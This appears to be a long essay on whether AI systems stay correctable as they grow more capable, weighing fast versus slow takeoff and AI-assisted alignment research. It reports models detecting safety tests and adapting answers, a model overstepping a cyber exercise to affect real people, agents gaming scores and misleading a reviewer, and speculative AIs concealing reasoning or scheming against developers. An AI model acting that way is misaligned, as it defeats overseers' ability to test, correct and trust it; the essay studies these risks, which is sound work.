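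Developments since 2021 look more like Christiano's description of the years before a critical try. Coding systems have improved version by version, and spending on AI has grown enormously. But Yudkowsky had said his view permitted this too, so these developments support Christiano's account of those years more than they support any account of the try itself.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

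Yudkowsky and Soares make the case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe modern AI as grown rather than crafted, because engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's outputs score well, and nobody chooses the resulting motives. They argue that those motives will probably be strange, much as humans' taste for energy-rich food led them to invent zero-calorie sweeteners. An AI powerful enough to act on such motives would, in their view, have little reason to leave people alive.

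The book divides history into the time before AI is able to kill everyone and the time after. It argues that engineers have to learn everything they need before that point to build a solution that works afterward. It compares this with launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't retrieve after launch. It also draws on nuclear reactors, where a runaway reaction can happen too fast for operators to respond, and on computer security, where an intelligent opponent searches for the one case the designers overlooked. The book argues that AI combines all these difficulties, and it calls for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

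In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith responds to one of the book's central arguments. He argues that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. A bank can employ cashiers who don't share its owners' ambitions, as long as they don't steal. Carlsmith's wider plan is to control both what AI systems want and what options they have, well enough for people to use the systems' labour.

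This reply weakens the step from "strange motives" to "everyone dies", and it suits instruction-following AI particularly well, since such an AI does not need a complete set of human values. It does not remove the problem of the first critical try, because the situations that matter include the AI's first real chance to seize power, and developers cannot observe beforehand how it will behave then. Limiting the AI's options makes such chances rarer, but a rapid gain in capability might give it options that nobody had thought to block.

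### What is left when the window closes

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about speed, and the time available to correct an AI shrinks to nothing, some instructions will lose their value sooner than others because they take much longer to have an effect.

| Instruction | Window of a year | Window of a day | No window |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Accept retraining", given after a failure | Useful, perhaps several times | Probably too slow | Useless |
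| "Stop", given after a failure | Useful | Useful if someone notices in time | Useless |
| "Check with us before acting", given in advance | Useful, and people can reword it | Useful, with little chance to reword it | Useful if it is right the first time |

A standing order still works during rapid progress because the AI applies it itself, as fast as it thinks. The order "Check with us before acting" also gives the AI's principal time to respond. If an AI becomes a hundred times more capable overnight but still waits for an answer before doing anything important, its principal can take a week to reply. An order not to improve itself would be a standing order of the same kind.

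However, the instruction has to be right the first time. Suppose the developers tell an AI to check before doing anything irreversible, and it copies itself to a second data centre without asking because it could delete the copy later. In a slow takeoff, they would notice and add copying to the list. In a very fast one, they would have no time to correct the AI's first interpretation. An AI that is trying to do what its principals mean should ask about doubtful cases, so the exact wording matters less than whether the AI has that aim.

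People must also understand what they are approving. Yudkowsky argues in the MIRI essay that they will not understand a plan made by something much smarter than they are. He compares them to people in the thirteenth century looking at the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not know why the air would come out cold, because the design relies on physical laws they have never heard of. Waiting for approval then protects people only if the AI explains the consequences honestly, or if they refuse plans they do not understand and give up much of the benefit.

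If an AI remains obedient as it becomes far more powerful, its principal can still tell it to stop and expect it to do so. The chance to correct it therefore remains, provided it has not already done irreversible harm. A fast takeoff instead removes the chance to repair obedience that was faulty from the start or that failed as the AI became more capable.

A simple calculation shows what this does to the comparison with value-aligned AI. Let p be the chance that an instruction-following AI's obedience and standing orders work without any repair, and c the chance that people correct a failure in time. Let v be the chance that a value-aligned AI's built-in values are good enough at the first attempt, and assume that it would resist correction if they were not. The instruction-following AI then turns out well with probability p + (1 − p)c, and its advantage is

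p − v + (1 − p)c.

As the time for correction runs out, c falls to zero and the instruction-following AI's advantage shrinks to p − v. With made-up values of 50% for p, 30% for v and 60% for c, the instruction-following AI succeeds 80% of the time and the value-aligned one 30%, an advantage of 50 percentage points. Without any chance of correction, the advantage is 20 points. It would disappear only if obedience were no easier to get right the first time than values.

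Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think it is easier to make an AI obedient than to teach it human values. The MIRI essay describes human values as far too complicated to teach an AI on the first attempt, and calls corrigible AI less unworkable, but still lethally unworkable. Soares recommends giving the first AGIs simple, limited goals and leaving the question of what humanity values for later. But they consider both approaches very unlikely to succeed, so the difference offers little comfort.

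However, an AI with exactly the right values would have its own reason to preserve them as it became more capable, whereas Yudkowsky thinks obedience runs against the incentives of any capable agent. He likens instilling obedience to training a system that has mastered arithmetic to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. The system might learn the exception, but the exception would probably break down when it met new problems. Herd would answer that following instructions is the AI's main goal, so it does not conflict with a deeper one. If training does instil that goal, the AI has reason to keep it too.

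## The view that more time would not be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a rapid gain in capability to end the period in which people can correct an AI. Jeremy Gillen doubts that the length of that period matters much. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (December 2025), he argues that engineers will soon fix every fault their tests can reveal and then have nothing left to work on, because the remaining faults will appear only under untested conditions. A company with ten years to correct its AI might therefore end up little better off than a company with one year.

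Gillen objects to the plan of starting with a roughly corrigible AI and perfecting it by trial and error. He thinks Christiano's image of a basin makes this plan look safer than it is. He does not object to corrigibility itself, or to theoretical research into what would keep an AI correctable.

### A ship tested on a lake

Suppose a shipbuilder has to design a new kind of cargo ship. The builder has an unlimited budget and can test the ship on a lake as often as necessary, but must then assure the customer that it will survive a storm in the middle of the ocean after ten years of wear.

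The first ships leak, move sluggishly or handle badly under certain loads. Tests on the lake reveal all these faults, and the builder makes changes until the ship passes every test. Gillen considers this the easy part. Because the lake never produces waves like an ocean storm's, the builder has to estimate the greatest stress such waves could cause, calculate how strong each part must be, and test the parts separately. The design also has to allow for salt, sea life, minor collisions and mistakes by the crew. Another hundred trips across the lake would teach the builder almost nothing about these hazards.

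For an AI developer, the lake corresponds to testing a system that controls very little, has learned little since its training and has not thought about how to improve itself. The storm corresponds to the system's situation after it has helped to run ten large research projects. By then it has designed improvements to itself with the engineers' approval, learned to avoid its common mistakes and thought hard about why it acts as it does. This distribution shift happens gradually as people use the AI for research, so it can occur in a slow takeoff as well as a fast one.

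Shipbuilders can prepare for the ocean because they know a good deal about steel, waves and corrosion. Gillen thinks AI engineers can do little more than guess how a change in training will affect behaviour in very different conditions. The easiest way to get rid of a bad behaviour is to collect examples of it and train the model against them. The behaviour then disappears, but the engineers do not know whether they have removed its cause. A coding agent that has stopped deleting failed tests may have learned to write better code, or it may have learned that its developers look for deleted tests.

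### Faults that appear only later

Gillen illustrates the hidden faults with examples from human psychology, though he warns that an AI's mind may work quite differently. People may want something they have never seriously considered because it was out of reach. They may keep habits that please their parents and teachers, then drop those habits after examining them closely. Or they may behave well by imagining what a mentor would say, which works less well once they can predict what the mentor would overlook.

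An instruction-following AI could have a fault of the same kind. Suppose it defers to its principal only when it thinks the principal understands the matter better. At first this is nearly always true, so the AI passes every test of obedience. After ten research projects, it understands almost everything in the laboratory better than its principal does, and it rarely defers. It is still following the same rule, but the early tests could not distinguish that rule from one of always deferring.

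Gillen recommends an exercise for estimating how many such faults there might be. It involves taking one's most detailed theory of how an AI's mind could work, listing the design flaws that would pass every available test but cause trouble later, and judging how likely each one is. After doing this several times, he concluded that trial and error is "near guaranteed to fail". He concedes that the exercise can mislead in both directions, because people looking for flaws may think of far-fetched ones, while people who start from the intended design may fail to imagine how else it could turn out. His conclusion is therefore a personal judgement, and he tells readers to repeat the exercise instead of relying on his result.

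### Why going slowly barely helps

Developers could respond by continuing to test while conditions change. They would give the AI a little more research to do each month, constantly try to provoke bad behaviour, and train away whatever they found. A slow takeoff would give them years to do this.

Gillen expects this to help very little. By this stage the AI is a better researcher than the people testing it. If it discovers that it would prefer not to be corrected, it will probably also know when people are testing it, and it can give the answers they want. The engineers are also still repairing faults by adding examples to the training data, which may remove the evidence of a fault without fixing it.

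Gillen gives two reasons to doubt that reading the AI's written reasoning would solve this. First, an AI may have no thoughts about a future temptation until it realises that the opportunity exists, so there may be nothing to read beforehand. Second, language models do a lot of planning before they write each word, and a future AI with the same ability could consider how a thought would look to its overseers before writing it down.

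In the scenario Gillen thinks most likely, engineers find a few passages in the AI's reasoning that worry some of them. The company retrains the AI, and the new version produces far fewer such passages. After perhaps two more rounds of retraining there are none, so the company trusts the AI more and gives it more freedom to experiment and improve itself. At some point, which Gillen does not try to predict, the AI stops cooperating, even though the company had time for several complete corrections and made them all.

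Gillen makes the same criticism of *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. In its more hopeful ending, a company slows down and builds Safer-1, an AI whose reasoning people can read. The company tries several training environments, reads the reasoning to see which goals each one produces, and trains Safer-2 in a better environment. Gillen argues that this procedure selects for reasoning that looks corrigible. There are many ways for an AI to look corrigible without being so, and he expects this of Safer-2. The company nevertheless relies on Safer-2 to check Safer-3, whose reasoning people can no longer follow.

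Gillen concludes that a slow takeoff is just as bad as a fast one if engineers cannot learn what they need from their tests. He adds that speed would have mattered if engineers understood AI better, and that it could matter again if developers started building AI differently.

### Training that conceals problems

A disagreement from 2022 concerns how much evidence a slow takeoff would produce. Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, argues that in a fast takeoff the danger never looks much more obvious than it did when he was writing, so the people who were already worried would have to do most of the research. In a slow takeoff, he argues, many alignment problems would first appear in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. Companies would want to fix those systems, so safety researchers could concentrate on the problems companies were likely to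 miss.

In a comment that April, the alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that developers train systems to conceal problems by default, and that a slow takeoff would therefore yield little evidence of them.

This kind of concealment can happen even when the AI isn't scheming and the developer is honest. For example, a company might train an AI to summarise financial reports by rewarding it for high marks from human raters, who deduct marks for each error they spot. The AI can get higher marks by making fewer errors or by making errors that are harder to spot, and training rewards both equally. After a year the raters spot far fewer errors, but nobody knows how many the summaries contain.

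Wentworth's claim is strongest for work like this, where human judgement is the only measure of success. It is weaker where failures show up whatever people thought of the work. If an AI's code crashes when customers run it, for example, the company will find out however good the code looked. Shlegeris's prediction therefore seems reasonable for problems that cause visible failures in weaker systems. But people mostly have to judge obedience to a principal from behaviour, and a system that has learned to please its judges would seem obedient even if it were not.

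Gillen's argument adds faults that have not yet had an occasion to appear. Even perfect raters would miss those.

### Objections and answers

In the discussion of Gillen's essay, one commenter asked why an AI could not warn its principal as it entered the new conditions. The problem would no longer be speculative, and the AI might still care enough about its principal to report it. Gillen accepted that this could happen, but he thought most such changes would be abrupt. He said people usually notice all at once that they no longer approve of a habit. He made an exception for an AI that defers only to people who know more than it does. Its opinion of how much they know might change gradually, and it might feel that it ought to tell them.

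Another commenter pointed out that people often keep a habit long after they have stopped approving of it. People also tend to lose their religion in stages, with particular doubts and a growing suspicion that they will change their minds. Engineers who retrain an AI at each sign of doubt would be like a pastor whom a believer consults about every new objection.

Gillen thought this a decent comparison and agreed that the pastor sometimes succeeds. But he said that each stage can be a long, unacknowledged build-up followed by a crisis, and that an AI doing AI research would have more ways to change itself than a person has, and more reason to use them. He denied that the only possibilities were a problem too distant to see and an AI too far gone to report it. He said an AI could move from the first state to the second in many ways, most of them hard to catch.

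That is a weaker claim than the one he started with, and it allows that more time could help. If an AI changed its mind over three months and answered questions honestly throughout, engineers who questioned it every week would have about a dozen chances to find out. However, a slow takeoff does not guarantee a slow change of mind, because an AI could take years to start reconsidering its obedience and then change its mind in an afternoon.

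The first commenter also asked whether the argument assumed that the AI had no real wish to be corrigible, since an AI with that wish would presumably keep it after thinking about itself more carefully. Gillen answered that this was closer to a conclusion than a premise. He thinks an AI is unlikely to start without flaws, because many different motives would produce the same good behaviour in training. He also does not expect later repairs to remove flaws that nobody can see.

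The commenter replied that a long list of events that might expose a bad motive is no evidence that the motive is bad, and that one would need a list of ways training could have produced a bad motive. Gillen agreed that training has to leave a flaw and that new conditions have to reveal it. His argument therefore depends on how often training leaves such flaws, which critics of Soares's sharp left turn also dispute. A slow takeoff might be quite safe if these flaws are rare.

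One commenter replied with the ship example, explaining that engineers don't have to wait ten years to learn how rust weakens a bolted joint. They damage the paint on copies of the joint, leave the copies in warm seawater until they have ten years' worth of corrosion, which takes about a month, and then measure their strength. The commenter expected a mature science of AI safety to have many such methods, guessed that researchers were about a tenth of the way there, and worried that they would not finish in another five years.

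Gillen argues that extending the results of safe tests to unsafe conditions requires more theory than anyone has now. The seawater test works because engineers know how corrosion in the tank relates to corrosion at sea. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how ten research projects would affect an AI's motives. But researchers might acquire it, so the two sides are closer than they seem. If the missing theory would take fifteen years to develop, a two-year takeoff would be too short, and thirteen more years would be extremely valuable.

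### What Herd and Harms have revised

Gillen's argument has changed the minds of two people who had relied on some version of the basin. Herd, who had planned to turn partial alignment into full alignment through questions and repairs, commented that he now agrees "there really isn't much of a basin". He still expects real help from an AI of roughly human ability that believes it is aligned. But he expects it to turn against its makers once it realises it is not aligned, or meets conditions very unlike its training.

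Herd now thinks the current path is more likely than not to kill everyone, though he sees a great deal of uncertainty and thinks fairly small changes to alignment methods might be enough. He therefore favours working on those methods while also trying to slow or stop AI development. He wondered whether some optimists believe the ocean is much like the lake, so that a ship built to twice the necessary strength would be safe. He doubts that the two are so alike, because current training is so different from what the first AGI will encounter. He would be a good bit more optimistic if he were confident that developers would at least try to reduce that difference. Gillen replied that he did not see how they could do so, even in theory.

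The other is Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, who had proposed an AI whose only goal is corrigibility. It would try to empower its principal and avoid manipulating them. Harms still considers this the least bad way to build AGI, although he thinks waiting would almost certainly be wiser. Conversations with Gillen, Wentworth and another researcher led him to revise three parts of the proposal.

Harms now thinks the image of a basin hides a difficulty, because it suggests that an almost corrigible AI needs only a small adjustment. Two AIs that behave almost identically can have very different designs, so the last small improvement in behaviour might require an almost entirely new mind. Such a large change could easily produce an AI that is not corrigible at all. Harms says that the success of small adjustments was an extra assumption. He is not confident it is true, though he does not claim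 to know that small adjustments would fail.

Harms has also come to expect that finding and repairing faults will stop producing results long before the AI is reliably corrigible. He compares this to a mechanic who replaces parts in a grinding engine until the noise stops. The mechanic can then run the engine under normal conditions to check whether the fault is gone too. With AGI, that test could be an irreversible catastrophe, so engineers would need a theory of how minds work to know what else to check.

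The remaining revision concerns an error in his mathematics. Harms had tried to define how much power a principal has, so that an AI could aim to increase it. In simplified form, his definition was the average value of

v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′)).

Here v and v′ are two sets of values picked at random, and v( ) measures how good an outcome is according to the first set. The function f is the AI's policy. Its inputs are the principal's real values and the values their actions suggest, in that order, and its output is the outcome the AI brings about. The first term is large if the AI acts on the values that the principal's actions suggest. Harms subtracted the second term as a baseline, so that a principal whose choices made no difference would have zero power.

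The subtraction creates a loophole. In the first term, the principal's real and apparent values are chosen separately at random, so they usually differ. In the second term, they are always the same. An AI can therefore score higher by obeying when they differ and causing a disaster when they match. With made-up numbers, suppose an outcome is worth 10 if it is what v favours, 0 if it serves some unrelated values, and −100 if it is a disaster by almost any standard. An AI that always obeys scores 10 − 0 = 10, while one that uses the loophole scores 10 − (−100) = 110. Real people's actions usually match their values, so the second AI would cause a disaster in the real world.

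None of the researchers who read the proposal seemed to notice the error, though Harms says few people checked the mathematics. He found it the following year while working on a simplified problem. The time helped because he spent it on theory. If developers had trained an AI on the formula and watched it while it was still weak, they might have seen nothing wrong until it was powerful enough to cause a disaster.

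### Tests that models recognise

Gillen wrote that passing a test of corrigibility is not hard for an AI that knows it is being tested. By late 2026, models could often tell when they were. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that OpenAI has found this in its newer systems. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for the same thing in its own models, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results. In one set of automated tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantial choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with about a third for three earlier models.

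A model's written reasoning does not always show that it suspects a test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, suspected a test without writing anything about it.

These figures make a good test result weaker evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use. If the model recognised the test, engineers learn only how it behaves when it thinks they are watching. The figures do not show that the models behave worse in ordinary use. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour, or in which direction.

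A case from 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a fault in a model has been fixed or only hidden. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left the model connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. When Anthropic investigated this and similar incidents, it found that its models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic had already described milder forms of both faults in its reports on earlier models.

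So weaker forms of these faults did appear first, as people who favour gradual progress would predict, but this warning did not prevent the more serious incidents. Newer models have behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they are aware that they are being evaluated. The correction worked if the reason is better training, but if it is awareness, Anthropic may have repeated the sequence of events that Gillen fears.

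METR's judgement of Anthropic's methods also gives his view some support. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that hidden, severe misalignment was very unlikely in its models, partly because of the company's experience with earlier ones. It acknowledged that models might be aware of testing more often than the company believed, and that their tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

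Limited capability makes a model safer, but progress removes that protection. If Anthropic had spent the following year improving its models without improving its methods of detection, it would have had another year of experience but less reason to feel safe. However, METR did accept some evidence that accumulates with time. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it drew some of its confidence from the model's public deployment. Use by many people can reveal faults that a laboratory misses, but it is weaker evidence about situations that no user can create, such as an AI's first real chance to take control of its own training.

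### How the value of extra time depends on its use

Suppose an AI has 100 faults, of which tests can reveal 80, and engineers repair half of the visible ones each month. The table shows how many faults remain under three assumptions. All the numbers are invented.

| Months of work | Every repair is genuine | A quarter of repairs only hide the fault | Every repair is genuine, and research makes a tenth of the hidden faults visible each month |
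|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 30 | 48 | 28 |
| 12 | 20 | 40 | 7 |
| 24 | 20 | 40 | 2 |

If testing never improves, the second year achieves nothing, which is Gillen's point. If some repairs only hide the fault, as Wentworth's claim implies, twice as many faults remain, but the tests show the same steady improvement, so the engineers cannot tell which case they are in. Extra time stays useful only if research keeps exposing faults that earlier tests missed. The calculation leaves out any new faults that appear as the AI becomes more capable, and these would make the first two cases worse.

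Gillen agrees that each repair improves the odds a little, and he describes one way the current approach could end well. At some stage the engineers, or the AIs working with them, would realise that they are not nearly good enough at finding and fixing faults, and would push for a pause to develop AI that people can understand. At a minimum, researchers would have to be able to read an AI's beliefs and desires and verify that these are the ones it acts on. They could then use small experiments on parts of an AI to learn something about how the whole would behave in new conditions. Gillen thinks the work would still be hard, but engineers would no longer run out of problems they can see.

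A slow takeoff does not by itself provide this kind of time. Developers keep releasing stronger models, engineers repair the new visible faults in each one, and the falling number of complaints may persuade developers that deeper research is unnecessary.

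## The view that AI help can keep correction in step

Gillen counts the time available for correction in years of engineers' work. Others think calendar time is the wrong measure, because the AI that speeds up progress can also speed up finding and fixing faults. Six months is very little time for fifty safety researchers, but it might be enough if they could also run thousands of copies of an AI that does safety research as well as they do.

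Carlsmith makes a detailed case for this view in *AI for AI safety*, which describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI helps people build more capable AI. In the safety loop, people use AI they can already handle safely to make the next generation safe, then use that generation in the same way. The safety loop can keep ahead of the capability loop, or it can restrain it by giving people better ways to assess danger and hold back. Carlsmith most fears that AI labour will speed up the capability loop while safety work still has to wait for people.

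Some of this help would give people more time to correct an AI rather than make correction faster. For example, Carlsmith expects AI systems to improve computer security. Better security could stop a faulty AI from copying itself to other machines, so that people could still correct it by instruction.

Carlsmith's main hope is for AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could build an alignment MVP and have its help with the rest. They might also be able to build one even if they couldn't align a superintelligence by themselves. Carlsmith concludes that he was asking the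 wrong question when he used to ask how hard alignment would be for humans alone.

The plan depends on a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI can transform safety work but cannot yet overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Carlsmith is not sure that this range exists, or that it will last long enough to be useful, since companies could pass through it almost at once if progress is rapid. He therefore still wants people to slow down. If they can hold back AI development only for a limited time, he thinks there is a case for doing it in this range, where AI labour can use the time for safety work. He admits that a plan to race towards danger and stop at the last moment invites doubt about whether developers would manage to stop.

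In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) want people to stay involved throughout the research. They propose training AI specifically to work with human researchers, from choosing problems to analysing errors, instead of aiming for AI that improves itself alone. They expect this to be faster, because people and AI are currently good at different things, and safer, because people can steer at each step. They offer no experiment to support either claim. Carlsmith is more willing to let AI systems do research on their own while people review the results and step in when they find a problem.

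### The human share of a correction

A hypothetical correction takes 60 days. AI can do 40 days of the work, such as reproducing the failure, preparing training data and running tests. People spend the other 20 days judging what went wrong and whether the fix is good enough to release. If AI does its part ten times faster, that part takes four days and the whole correction takes 24.

If capability growth also becomes ten times faster, its doubling time falls from 3.6 months to about 11 days. The engineers then finish a correction in less than half the time it used to take, but they are further behind when they finish. By the formula 2^(L/D), capability grows about 4.6-fold during the correction, up from about 1.5-fold.

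The table varies the number of days that need human judgement. In every row, the correction originally takes 60 days, the AI comes to do its share of the work ten times faster, and capabilities also grow ten times faster.

| Days of human judgement | New length of correction | Growth in capability during it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 days | 1.5-fold |
| 5 | 10.5 days | 1.9-fold |
| 10 | 15 days | 2.6-fold |
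| 20 | 24 days | 4.6-fold |
| 40 | 42 days | 14-fold |

In the 20-day case, correction would still fall behind even if the AI did its share of the work instantly, because capability would grow about 3.5-fold while people were deciding.

Cutting the correction time from 60 days to 24 makes correction 2.5 times faster, so engineers are better off than before if capability growth has sped up by less than that. If growth had only doubled in speed, capability would grow about 1.4-fold during a correction, slightly less than before.

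Capability research needs human judgement too, since people choose the projects and approve the expensive training runs. If people also did a third of that work, it would speed up by the same factor of 2.5, and correction would stay in step with it. This is a good argument for co-improvement, but only if people stay involved in building AI as well as in correcting it. A company that fully automated its capability research and kept people only in its safety work would be back at 4.6. Competitors would be tempted to do this unless Weston and Foerster are right that co-improvement is also faster.

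The tenfold speed-up also assumes that companies put enough AI to work on repairs. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its introduction to an interview with Ajeya Cotra recorded in October 2025, notes that AI companies say they will redirect resources to safety when the time comes, but that none has committed a particular share of its AI labour to it.

### Agents that repair measured failures

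In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much of the repair work AI can already do. They had AI agents try to reduce ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, here meaning abandoning the truth to agree with a user.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate evaluator then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent used its own and the other agents' results to plan its next attempt. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method that scored zero on any benchmark scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues rejected methods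 that significantly weakened the model's general abilities and did not let the agents copy answers from a stronger model.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. Models trained with their top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better on almost every failure.

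These results are some evidence against Gillen's fear that engineers only train away the examples they have collected. But when the agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, much as he would expect. Even the unseen benchmarks cover only conditions that people already know how to create.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

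Another trial came closer to having one generation align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and brought the early version to 65% on an automated audit covering the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the early version's score on that same audit, which probably inflated the result.

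These results are impressive but cover only part of a correction. Other people had already noticed the ten failures, defined them and built tests for them, and nobody had to decide whether a retrained model was safe to release. The experiments support a large speed-up in the 40 days of the example but provide much less evidence about the other 20.

Some repairs will also be harder to speed up. Chen and colleagues note that certain failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so an AI researcher could not test hundreds of ideas against them in a weekend. They worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

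### Judging research without a score

Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people check it. Some work aims to raise a number, and anyone can see whether it went up. Ordinary science relies on experiments and mathematics, which people have a good record of evaluating. In what he calls conceptual research, people can do little except think about whether an argument is right. Capability research has plenty of numbers to raise. Alignment research includes all three kinds, and the question of whether an AI would stay obedient if it became much more powerful is largely conceptual.

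Success at raising a score therefore need not carry over to research where experiments are slow or impossible. An agent that can make 150 quick attempts can try many bad ideas and use the score to reject them. That may be why human guidance added nothing in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. A team whose experiment takes two months has to choose well beforehand, and if nobody can run the decisive experiment, the team can rely only on its judgement.

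In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher felt strongly confident and had scored one at least two points above the other. They then asked AI models which proposal in each pair the researcher had preferred.

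Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would pick the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and none of the others did clearly better than guessing. Swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also favoured proposals that closely answered the question that had prompted them, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the team removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

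The human figure of 77% applies only to pairs selected for being clear, and before discussion the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the researchers had talked their judgements over and the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators conceded that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with experts who may themselves have been wrong.

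Baig and colleagues write in their online introduction to *TASTE* that future models could close the gap. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and its overall score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. But with only 92 pairs, a score has to be about ten points from 50% before luck is unlikely to explain it, and even Fable 5's 60% only just meets that threshold.

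A model can also be very capable without having good judgement. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will like.

Results from research outside AI safety are mixed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models with papers that researchers later published in 2026. The models proposed the same topics and methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete plans. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success, so a reviewer with little time could overrate them.

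A model may also be a poor reviewer because it approves too much. In one comparison in *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, recognised all the sound proposals but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the unsound proposals but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones.

On the other side, a personal blog post, *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, reports a test by Anthropic on real research sessions. Claude Opus 4.7 suggested a better next step than the human researcher in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos did in 60%. The report is second-hand, and choosing the next step in a project that a person has already set up may be easier than choosing the project. But if the figures are right, AI could soon take over some of the 20 human days, and the table shows how much difference even ten of them would make.

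### A helper with the same flaw

An AI that helps to correct its successor has usually had much the same training, so it may share the fault it is meant to find. For example, the AI from the previous section defers to its principal only when it thinks the principal understands the matter better. If its developers ask it to check whether the next model is properly obedient, and that model follows the same rule, it will see nothing wrong and honestly report that the model is obedient.

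*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this sort of error could defeat the whole plan without any sabotage. If the AIs doing the research fail to find a way to align the next model and everyone knows it, people can at least stop. It is worse if the research looks convincing but contains a mistake that neither people nor the AIs can see, because people then go ahead with confidence.

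A scheming helper, meaning one that secretly works against its developers to gain power, could do more damage. It could slip errors into its research, or hold back good ideas and let people conclude that the problem was too hard.

The agents in the experiments by Chen and colleagues sometimes cheated. A monitoring system caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as best came from cheating. However, the agents, the reviewer and the judge that confirmed the cases of cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8, so the 2.4% would not include cheating that this model fails to recognize. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

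Carlsmith gives three replies to the danger of scheming. Scheming may not arise in the AIs needed for this work, which only have to match top human researchers. If it does arise, people may be able to detect and prevent it. If they can't, they might still get useful research out of a scheming AI by checking everything it produces, though he finds this option quite scary and thinks it would need very strong checks.

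To deal with an honest blind spot, he would begin with research that people can check by experiment and use it to improve their methods for checking the rest. For example, engineers could plant known faults in test models, count how many a helper finds, and then train better helpers. AI could do most of this work quickly, and the result would not depend on trusting the helper.

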